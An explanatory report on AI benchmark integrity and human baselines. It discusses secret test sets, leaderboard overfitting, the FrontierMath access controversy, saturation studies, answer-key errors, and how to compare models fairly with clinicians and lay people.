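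AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from AILuminate, a benchmark of dangerous requests about subjects such as weapons and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private set of prompts. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the non-profit which develops PySyft, reports that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. OpenMined had tested the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but only on GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. Trask and colleagues describe the 2026 procedure but do not give Gemini's scores.

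The protection holds as long as the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't collude. In this pilot the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. Google's services signed and verified the report on what software was running, and outsiders couldn't independently rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published code. Some of the code that ran Gemini also couldn't be inspected, because rewriting it with open components would have taken too much work. Trask and colleagues disclose all of this, and AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The method seems to defend well against test questions accidentally entering the training data, but ruling out deliberate cheating by Google still requires some trust in the company.

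### How a hidden set wears out

Even if a test stays secret, its top score can be inflated when developers make many submissions. Suppose they make 100 submissions to a test of 1,000 items, and every submission has a true accuracy of 70%. By chance, the scores will vary with a standard deviation of about 1.45 percentage points (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000). The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is 70 + 2.51 × 1.45, or about 73.6%. The top submission would be expected to score about 3.6 points above its true accuracy, even if nobody cheated or saw a question.

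This calculation assumes that the submissions succeed and fail independently. Real submissions tend to fail on the same items, especially if they are versions of one model. If the correlation between their scores were 0.75, the expected excess would be half as large, about 1.8 points, and with 100 identical submissions there would be none. However, a developer who uses each score to choose the next change can produce a larger excess, because each new version builds on the lucky guesses of the last.

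Cutting the number of submissions from 100 to ten only lowers the expected best score to 72.2%. Quadrupling the test to 4,000 items would halve the excess.

It also matters how much developers learn from each attempt, because exact scores can reveal the answer key. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a developer can change only that answer, resubmit, and see whether the total rises, falls or stays the same. At most two extra submissions identify the right option. Rounding scores to the nearest percent hides most such changes on a 1,000-item test. In 2015, Blum and Hardt proposed a stricter rule, under which the leaderboard shows a new score only if it clearly beats the same team's previous best. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, scores entrants on one part of the hidden data during the competition and uses another part for the final ranking. If the lucky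 winner above were tested on 1,000 fresh items, its expected score would be 70% again.

Reusing a test set has often done less harm than researchers feared. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that had been reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. If years of tuning to the old images had caused the drop, the newest models' gains should have shrunk on the new images, and they did not. Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. Another study that year, of more than 100 Kaggle competitions, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, these results come from systems trained mostly on fixed sets of labelled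 data, whereas a language model trained on much of the web may also encounter test questions in its training data.

Choosing the best of several scores is more of a problem when only some developers can do it. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people put questions to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. The questions keep changing, so there is no fixed answer key to leak. But according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a handful of companies could test several versions of a model in private and then choose which score to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. On the 1,000-item test above, the best of 27 equally good and independent versions would score about 2.9 points too high on average. Arena ratings come from votes, so that number gives only a rough idea of the advantage over a company that enters one model and has to accept its score.

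In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, thanked the researchers and promised improvements. But 404 Media reported that LMArena considered some of their numbers wrong and their account of the rankings misleading. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which sells its own language models and so has a stake in how the leaderboard runs.

### Who can still see the questions

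A hidden test set can still leak through the people who write and check it, since they have to see the questions. LiveClin needed 239 physicians, and any of them could have shared a question. The funder may see the test too, as contributors to FrontierMath learned in January 2025.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced in November 2024. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to email about the problems or write them up in shared online editors. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, and a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. A forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed out that many contributors hadn't known about the funding. Meyer (2025) covered the affair for *Fortune* in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: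 OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see them and their solutions. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. Epoch AI was finalising a further set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get only the questions. It admitted that it should have been more open with contributors.

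In a reply to the forum post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, because outsiders couldn't check it and developers often don't notice that they are training on test data. Others objected that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by running the test as often as it liked and keeping the versions that scored best. This is the same wearing-out problem, but with no limit on submissions. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed that the o3 score was genuine but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

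Later models offer some evidence on whether access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports results on a main set of 290 problems, and OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the other 53. OpenAI also had 28 of the 48 problems in the harder set, Tier 4, along with their solutions. The model solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI didn't have. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, showed the same pattern on Tier 4, solving 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of those it didn't.

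If access had given OpenAI's models a large advantage, they should have scored higher on the problems OpenAI had than on the held-out ones. On Tier 4 they scored lower, though the held-out problems may be easier. The ten-point gap on the main set is in the direction an advantage would produce, but with only 53 problems held out, its margin of error runs from about −5 to +25 points. Epoch AI doesn't treat either GPT-5.4 difference as statistically significant. OpenAI also had the text of all 290 questions in the main set, so the comparison there can detect only an advantage from having the solutions.

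It is hard to keep questions from a company whose model has to answer them. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, because of technical problems, staff tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website. The test included the held-out problems, so Epoch AI entered them into a service that OpenAI runs. The solutions stayed private, and OpenAI may never have looked at the questions. Some companies offer services that keep no logs, but even a careful evaluator who tests a closed model in the ordinary way relies on the company not to look at or use the questions. Each new company whose model takes the test also receives them.

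### Do private benchmarks last longer?

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems from one another. If leaked answers push every model towards the top, private benchmarks should saturate more slowly than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues tested this and five other hypotheses on 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (ICML 2026). They took most candidates from 61 reports by major AI developers, keeping only benchmarks that appeared in at least five, and added others to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers then recorded each benchmark's age, size, language, question format and other properties.

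The saturation index compares the best score on a benchmark, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅. Dividing the gap by its standard error, which estimates how much the gap might vary by chance, gives *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE. The index is exp(−*R*²), which equals 1 when the top five are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so *R* is about 0.30 and the index is 0.92, which counts as very high.

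The standard error of 3.4 points is large for a 500-question test with scores this high because Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root. They did this to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, but it means MATH-500 counts as if it had about 22 questions. With all 500, the standard error would be about 0.7 points and the index would be 0.14, which counts as low. When they tried the full question counts on all 60 benchmarks, their order changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any count of saturated benchmarks.

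With their preferred setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7). The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but in a model that combined all the properties, age and size were the most consistent predictors. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Multilingual benchmarks also seemed less saturated than English-only ones, but they were younger, with an average age of 33 months compared with 49. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks.

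The 56 public and 4 private benchmarks in the sample had similar saturation index values. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers not to rely on private test sets alone as a long-term defence against saturation.

Four private benchmarks are too few to show much. Even if none of them were saturated, the best possible result for secrecy, the result would miss the usual 5% threshold. Since 29 of the 60 benchmarks are saturated, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Comparing the index values can detect more than a yes-or-no count, but with four cases the difference would still have to be large. The paper also doesn't name the four, and "private" can mean different things. For example, OpenAI can see most of FrontierMath, which is among the 60.

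Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation, which is different from contamination, so a larger sample would not settle whether secrecy prevents contamination. A private benchmark will saturate if all the best models master the task, even if no question has leaked. Conversely, if one company's model has seen the answers, its score may pull away from the rest and make the benchmark look less saturated. LiveBench, which replaces questions regularly to limit contamination, has a saturation index of 0.99 with the top models at about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation, with the leading models bunched together well short of solving the test. The study gives benchmark makers a weak reason to doubt that secrecy will keep a test useful for ranking models, but it didn't measure whether scores on private tests are less inflated.

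### Wrong answers that outsiders cannot find

When a benchmark is private, only its makers and the people they give access to can find wrong answers in its key. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted staff review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version came out on 12 June. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Only twelve problems are public, so outside mathematicians had little chance to find errors in the others.

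Errors in the answer key limit what a score can show. If a tenth of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90%, and a model that scores much higher has probably seen the key.

Secrecy doesn't account for all of these errors. SWE-bench Verified had been public for about 18 months when OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it reviewed, and Epoch AI found the FrontierMath errors without publishing the problems. Outsiders can check a public test, and some will do so without pay, though not reliably. The makers of a private test have to organise the checking themselves.

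Medical answers also go out of date. Suppose the group with the 500-question benchmark keeps 200 questions private, and a new guideline then changes the recommended drug in one of them. A model that follows the new guideline loses a mark, and outside pharmacists can't see the question to correct it. The group could ask independent clinicians to review the hidden questions every year under a confidentiality agreement, although each reviewer is one more person who might leak them. It could also publish old questions when it replaces them. Outsiders could then check the answers behind past scores, but developers would get more examples to train on.

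## What makes a comparison with human performance sound?

Even if no answers have leaked and the answer key is right, the hospital manager can't tell whether 83% is a good score on the invented 500-question benchmark. A human baseline can help, but researchers collect baselines for three purposes, and a baseline that suits one purpose can mislead people who use it for another.

The easiest thing to show is that people can solve the questions at all. The group could give its 500 questions to a few good doctors, let them use textbooks and talk to each other, and set no time limit. If their answers nearly always match the key, the questions are probably clear and the key is probably right. But their score would be weak evidence of how well doctors do alone and with a time limit.

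A human comparison group can show how hard the items are if its members come from a defined population and work alone, and if the paper reports how much their scores vary. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), 46 people each played 100 rounds of a game in which random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Their success rates ran from about 37% to 77%, with most between 55% and 67%. That range overlaps the scores of the best language models tested, so the human average alone would not show how much the comparison depends on the person.

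Claims that a model equals or beats people are the hardest to support, because the people and the model must take the same test under comparable conditions, and there must be enough people to rule out luck. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known claim that an image classifier had outperformed humans, in which the human score came from a single annotator. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found similar claims about language understanding ungrounded, but also found the evidence too weak to show that people were still ahead. Models have improved enormously since then, but that doesn't make a poorly measured human score more reliable.

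### Who takes the test

A human score is hard to interpret unless readers know who took the test. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, recruited 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers, which gives it three reference groups. *RAIL* (2026), a listening benchmark, sought ordinary adults with normal hearing. *GAIN* (2026), which tests decisions where following a rule may conflict with a goal, accepted only people aged 23 or over with work experience. On a medical test, a comparison with clinicians means something different from a comparison with lay people.

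Experts also need questions from their own field. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, matched each expert to questions in a suitable subfield. Otherwise, a physicist's guesses about cell biology would have counted as expert performance. Nearly three quarters of these experts held doctorates, and none had helped build the benchmark. Cowley and colleagues likewise advise against testing members of the research team, who have their own ideas about how to do the task.

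### How many people

Suppose five doctors take the 500-question test and average 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, while the model scores 83%. Five doctors give only a rough idea of how doctors in general would do, so the model's eight-point lead may not mean that it would outscore the average doctor.

The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus *t* × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation, *n* is the number of people, and *t* is a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. For five people *t* is 2.78, so the interval extends 2.78 × 10/√5, or about 12 points, either side of the average. The true average for doctors like these could plausibly be from 63% to 87%. Since the model's score of 83% falls within that range, the group has not shown that the model is better than the average doctor.

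With the same average and spread, nine doctors would narrow the interval to about 7.7 points on either side, which just excludes 83%. The group should include a few more than nine, because the model's score also has a margin of error of about three points.

Even a precise human average supports only a limited claim. If doctors' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 75% and a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that scores 83% beats the average doctor. But about one doctor in five scores higher than the model, and a patient might do better with one of them.

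A human baseline can include many answers from only a few people. *RAIL* had 24 participants answer 100 questions each, for a total of 2,400 answers, or just under four for each of the 640 questions in its human test. *GAIN* collected seven decisions on each of 1,200 scenarios, or 8,400 in all. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so thousands of answers from a few people measure those people well but the wider population poorly. A confidence interval calculated from the number of answers instead of the number of people would be far too narrow.

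### Recruitment, pay and effort

People who are bored, rushed or badly paid may do worse than they could, which makes the model look better by comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, points out that if experts score too low on a test of dangerous knowledge, a model that outscores them may seem more dangerous than it is.

Cowley and colleagues demonstrate their advice with an image-recognition study on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They ran a pilot to see how fast people worked, then set the pay per task to come to roughly $15 an hour. A tenth of the trials were attention checks or had an obvious answer, and 134 people remained after quality checks. *GAIN* used dummy scenarios that told workers which action to choose, so anyone who chose differently had probably not read the text.

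Screening out careless people makes a baseline fairer, but it also changes who is in it. In HumanVQA, the picture-question study introduced earlier, Kang and colleagues rejected 33 online participants who did not finish within 140 minutes. The limit was sensible, but the people who remained may have been a little quicker or more practised than the whole group that signed up. Readers can judge such effects only if researchers report how many people they excluded and why.

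### Giving people and models the same test

Human testing is expensive, so researchers often use only part of a benchmark. The comparison is fair if they compare human and model scores on the same part. *RAIL* tested people on 640 questions drawn at random from about 6,000, with 20 for each of 32 abilities, and rescored the models on those 640.

Whether people or a program scores higher on a benchmark can depend on its mix of items. In Cowley and colleagues' study, people and an image-recognition program learned to sort strange computer-generated objects into classes. Both saw five examples of some classes and one example of another. On hard trials with the five-example classes, the program scored 79.6% and people 71.9%. On easy trials with the one-example class, people scored 95.8% and the program 54.4%.

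Giving people and models the same wording may not make the test equal. A program can store every pixel of a picture, while people forget, so Cowley and colleagues showed people blurred reminders of the objects. They used imaginary objects because people would have had years of experience with real ones that the program lacked. *SciPredict* asked its experts each question twice, the second time with the background material that models received in a matching test. *GAIN* gave people the models' instructions word for word, but let them press buttons where the models had to write structured text.

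### One set of pictures, four human scores

In HumanVQA (November 2026), Kang and colleagues tested how much such details matter by keeping the questions the same and varying how people saw the pictures. They took 96 items from each of ten sets of picture questions, 960 in all, and reduced each item to two possible answers. Of the 153 participants, who completed 35,136 trials in total, 100 did the main study online, 20 did it in person, and 33 took a later version with the original answer options.

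Online participants held a credit card to the screen and resized a box to match it, which let the researchers control how large the pictures appeared. Each person in the main study then answered 240 questions. The researchers rotated the items across participants so that each item appeared in all four viewing conditions, and nobody's result depended on getting easy pictures in one condition and hard ones in another.

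| Condition | Time with the picture | When people read the question | Human accuracy online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% |
| Free viewing | As long as they liked | After the picture | 75.8% |
| Guided search | As long as they liked | Before and after | 81.0% |

Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points when people had time to look, but only 1.8 points when they had 80 milliseconds, which is generally too little time to move their eyes. The total difference between the glimpse and guided search was 14 points (95% interval 12.5 to 15.6).

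Kang and colleagues gave the same items to 20 models. Thirteen scored above people in the glimpse condition, but only six scored above people in guided search. The other seven fell below the human score even though neither the models nor the questions had changed. The strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% and beat people in every condition, so the choice of human condition mattered most for mid-ranked models.

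The contrast between 13 and six probably overstates how much ordinary baselines differ, because few benchmark makers would show a picture for only 80 milliseconds. The 5.2-point gap between the two untimed conditions is a better guide to how much an unrecorded choice might change a baseline. That gap is still large enough to change the result of a close comparison, and Kang and colleagues' survey found that benchmark papers almost never describe viewing conditions.

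Three of the benchmarks had published their own human scores. Winoground, which tests whether models can match captions to pictures, reported 89.5%, close to the 87.5% that people reached in guided search. The other two published scores were much higher than any in HumanVQA. MMVP, a set of questions about visual details, reported 95.7%, compared with 82.5% in guided search. V\*, which asks about small objects in large pictures, reported 98.95%, compared with 60.6%.

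Kang and colleagues call these comparisons approximate. The published scores cover each full benchmark in its original format, while theirs cover 96 items with two options. But the difference in format can't easily explain the gaps, because two options make guessing easier and should have raised the new scores. MMVP's published score was also harder to achieve, since a person had to answer both questions in a pair correctly to get credit.

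For V\*, a likelier explanation is that people couldn't see the objects. HumanVQA showed pictures at a fixed size, at most 6.7 inches wide, and did not let people zoom in. In the glimpse condition, people scored 48% on V\*, no better than a coin toss. Kang and colleagues leave the V\* gap for later work and say that it does not diminish the original studies, whose human scores were meant only to show that people could solve the tasks. A score of 98.95% does show that, but it would be a poor basis for concluding that a model at 90% sees less well than people, unless both had equally good views of the picture.

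The answer format also affected scores. On 192 of the items, people in the main study chose between two options, while the later group chose among the original options, four on average. In guided search, accuracy was 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the original options. Much of that drop probably comes from guessing. If people who don't know an answer choose at random, 73.6% with two options means they knew about 47% of the answers, and 57.8% with four options means they knew about 44%. A human score from a two-option test therefore can't be compared directly with a model's score from a four-option test, even on the same questions.

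Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard reference for picture questions because it best matches how models receive the questions, but they don't treat it as the limit of human ability. For pictures with fine detail, they advise researchers to let people zoom in or to state that the display limited the human score.

### The average, the best or the group

Researchers can also get very different human scores from the same set of answers. Suppose five doctors each answer 75% of the questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their average score is 75%, but taking the majority answer to each question gives a score of about 90%. If researchers count a question as correct when at least one doctor gets it right, the score is 99.9%. A model that scores 83% would beat the average doctor but lose to the majority vote. Real doctors tend to miss the same questions,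 so a majority vote would help them less.

*How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, by Epoch AI, the organisation behind the problems, describes a 2025 competition at MIT in which about forty strong mathematics students and subject experts formed eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 problems, with prizes of up to $1,000. Whether OpenAI's o4-mini beat the humans depends on how their results are counted. The model solved 22% of the problems. The average team solved 19%, but 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team.

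These percentages amount to about four, five and eight of the 23 problems. The model beat the average team by less than one problem. The 35% figure favours people, because they had eight attempts at each problem and the model had one. The 19% figure probably understates their ability, because no team had experts in all four of the advanced fields. Epoch AI estimated that a fair human score on the competition would be between 20% and 30%.

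It then tried to estimate a human score for the whole benchmark, which had a different mix of easy and hard problems. Reweighting the results by difficulty gave 30% for the average team and 52% for the combined teams. But the same method predicted about 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19% on the full benchmark. The competition problems were evidently not a fair sample, and Epoch AI doubted the adjustment. Some of the marking may also have been wrong, because the competition took place before Epoch AI found serious errors in many FrontierMath problems.

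Newer models far outperform o4-mini, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* names GPT-6 Astra as the leader on mathematics benchmarks. The human figures still show how much the choice of summary matters. A model that scored 40% on the full benchmark would be above people according to one of the two estimates and below them according to the other.

For some tasks, no single human score makes sense. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked 117 people to answer items from nine benchmarks of social and common-sense judgement. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time, but on a benchmark about recognising supportive remarks they agreed only 45% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A model that scored 90% on that benchmark would match its labels more often than people do, but would not necessarily be better at recognising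 support.

Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which includes similar errors, doubts and disagreements. To test for human-like performance, they recommend comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's. This would suit questions about tone but not questions about drug doses, where a model should not copy human mistakes.

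### What STREAM requires

A reader can check these choices only if the developer reports them. STREAM lists three groups of details to report for any human baseline, each with a minimum version and a fuller one that earns full credit.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Their number and qualifications, including the field and the education or experience of any experts | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias, such as taking everyone from one research group |
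| Their results | Suitable summary statistics, such as the average | The statistical uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any important differences from the AI test |
| The conditions | The time allowed, and resources such as internet access | How the developer motivated people, how long they spent on a typical question, and any problems during the test |

The developer's own report on the model has to include these details, even if somebody else ran the human test or published it elsewhere. For the invented benchmark, "doctors averaged 75%" would not meet the minimum. The group would also have to say that there were five doctors, what they specialised in, how long they had and whether they could look things up. For full credit it would also have to give the 12-point margin, so that the manager would know not to make much of the model's lead.

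STREAM covers reporting, so a developer can earn full credit for honestly describing a weak baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that three model reports from spring 2025 differed from STREAM.

### When nobody can serve as the reference

Under STREAM, a developer with no human baseline has to give a reason and provide another way to interpret the score. The reason may be that a human test would cost too much, break the law or endanger people, as it would if the task involved making a banned substance. Or the comparison may be uninformative, because the task is trivial for people or because weaker models already score far above experts. That last reason depends on the quality of the earlier human test. If the old baseline came from five tired experts, it may understate what experts can do, and a developer shouldn't cite it as grounds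 for skipping a new one.

A developer whose model is not among the most capable can also interpret its score by comparing it with the score of one that is. STREAM warns that this can hide a slow rise in danger, since each new model may look unremarkable beside the last. Another option is to ask experts which scores would be worrying. In STREAM's invented example, eight biosecurity experts agree over three rounds that 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning and anything higher would be highly concerning. Such thresholds are easier to obtain than human test results, but they are opinions, and nobody has checked them against what people can do.

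Human baselines are harder to measure for long tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Length means the time a skilled person would need, so the human baseline is a time rather than a score. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

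If the estimates of human completion times are too long, the models' horizons will look too long. The published margins don't account for errors in these estimates. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, but it calculated the interval by resampling only tasks and test runs.

The problem grows as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models' abilities in AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If five skilled people each completed one 20-hour task, that would take 100 hours of work, and a benchmark needs many tasks. Researchers can time people on a sample of the long tasks and check how far off the time estimates were, although five tasks is a very small sample.

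Researchers can check the answers to some tasks without a human baseline. Ying and colleagues give mathematical proof and predicting protein structures as examples. In medicine, a model might predict from patients' current records who will have a stroke within five years. Few doctors make such forecasts precisely enough to serve as a baseline, but a hospital can compare the predictions with what later happened to the patients. It can also compare the model with the risk formula its doctors already use, which would be more useful for deciding whether to adopt the model than a comparison with doctors' unaided forecasts.

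## When should the comparison be with clinicians, and when with lay people?

A medical benchmark can involve hundreds of doctors and still have no clinician baseline, because the doctors may write the questions or grading criteria, or grade the models' answers, without taking the test themselves. Readers can compare a model's score only with the scores of people who took the test, so they may learn nothing about how doctors would have done from the number of physicians in a paper's abstract.

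For *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three licensed clinicians (a doctor, a social worker and a counsellor) help select the mental health conversations from a large OpenAI health benchmark, then scored 20 models on the 610 selected. No clinician answered the questions, so the results rank the models against one another but can't show how they compare with therapists.

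*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) used clinicians as graders. Three experts with psychiatric training rated ten replies to each of 1,000 messages about mental health, without knowing who wrote them. Nine replies came from models and one from a human. The human replies are an imperfect clinician baseline because they came from existing counselling datasets, and in one of these ChatGPT had reworded what the therapists said. A low rating for a reworded reply might reflect the rewording as much as the therapist.

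### Choosing people to fit the claim

The right people to test depend on what someone wants to say about the system.

| Claim | Who takes the test | What the comparison is |
|---|---|---|
| The system could do a specialist's job | Specialists in that field | Specialists against the system working alone |
| The system helps general practitioners | General practitioners | Those who have the system against those who don't |
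| The system helps the public decide what to do about symptoms | Lay people | Those who have the system against those who use whatever they would otherwise use |

Published comparisons often support a narrower claim than readers might assume. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model from the Korean company NAVER, summarises two well-known ones. In a remote simulated clinical exam, specialists rated the diagnostic chatbot AMIE above 20 primary care physicians on 30 of 32 qualities. Because the specialists were the graders, the result doesn't show how AMIE compares with specialists. MAI-DxO, a system that makes a language model act as a panel of doctors, diagnosed 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* more accurately than practising generalists did. A generalist would probably refer many such patients to a specialist, and the comparison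 doesn't show how the system would do against one.

Testing a system alone can also badly overstate how much it helps a doctor. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. Brodeur and colleagues found that doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. A hospital that bought either system because of its solo score would probably have seen much less improvement than it expected.

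### HealthBench and its 262 physicians

Physicians did all three jobs for HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic health conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. Physicians also wrote about 48,000 grading criteria. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades answers against these criteria using weighted points, as LiveMedBench does.

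Physicians then graded a sample of answers so that OpenAI could check GPT-4.1's marking. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) counts 60,896 physician grades on 29,511 model responses. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 against the physicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. *MeditronFO* (2026) calculates that individual physicians scored 0.67 against their colleagues on the same material. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with physicians about as much as they agree with each other, but physicians quite often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion.

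OpenAI got its baseline separately, by having physicians write answers, some from scratch and some starting from model answers. The Decoder reports that physicians without AI scored lowest. Those who started from answers by OpenAI's September 2024 models could improve them. By April 2025, the newer models o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the physicians, and physicians who started from those models' answers no longer improved them.

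OpenAI itself pointed out that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot. The scoring may add to this disadvantage, because an answer that includes more information can meet more criteria. The effect can be large. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, a model that the NAVER team trained with a reward for each criterion it met scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, but only 3.8 after an adjustment for length. A version trained on one overall judgement per answer wrote about half as much and scored 50.5, or 31.9 after the adjustment. A doctor who sends a worried patient four clear sentences could lose many points for what they leave out. The physicians' low scores are therefore good evidence that they write less complete chat replies than the models do, but weaker evidence that they give worse advice.

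It is also unclear which claim the HealthBench comparison supports, because some conversations are with patients and others with health professionals. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, labels 1,496 of its cases as professional-facing and 1,004 as lay-facing, and notes that HealthBench does not report this split.

The models in the physician comparison are now out of date. OpenAI later reported 67.2% on HealthBench for GPT-5-thinking, against 59.8% for o3 and 32.0% for GPT-4o. In the mental-health subset that Flathers and colleagues tested in 2026, GPT-4.1 came fifteenth of 20, well behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. The finding that doctors could improve a model's answers applies to the models of 2024. The scores of doctors working without AI should stay relevant for longer, since doctors change less from year to year than models do.

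OpenAI gave physicians better conditions in HealthBench Professional, which it released in April 2026. The benchmark has 525 cases in which a clinician asks for help, and *InclusionMed* (2026) describes its score as length-adjusted. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product with a medical search function. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, about the same as the physicians.

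About a third of the cases came from doctors who were trying to make models fail, and OpenAI deliberately over-represented the hardest conversations. That selection probably lowered the models' scores more than the physicians', which makes the models' lead more convincing. But OpenAI built the test, and its own product came first. The result is decent evidence that GPT-5.4, since superseded, wrote better answers to clinicians' queries than physicians did. It doesn't show that doctors with ChatGPT for Clinicians care for patients better than doctors without it, because the comparison didn't involve treating patients.

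### Lay people and chatbots

Many people now consult a chatbot before they see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used one for health information in the past year. Evaluations for these users should test whether they make better decisions with the chatbot than without it.

Bean and colleagues, based mainly at Oxford, tested this with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+. The control group could use whatever they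 would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no person in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Chose the right level of care, working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
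| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

The people who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. For example, if chatbot users succeeded a third of the time, the control group would have succeeded about 47% of the time. Chatbot users chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

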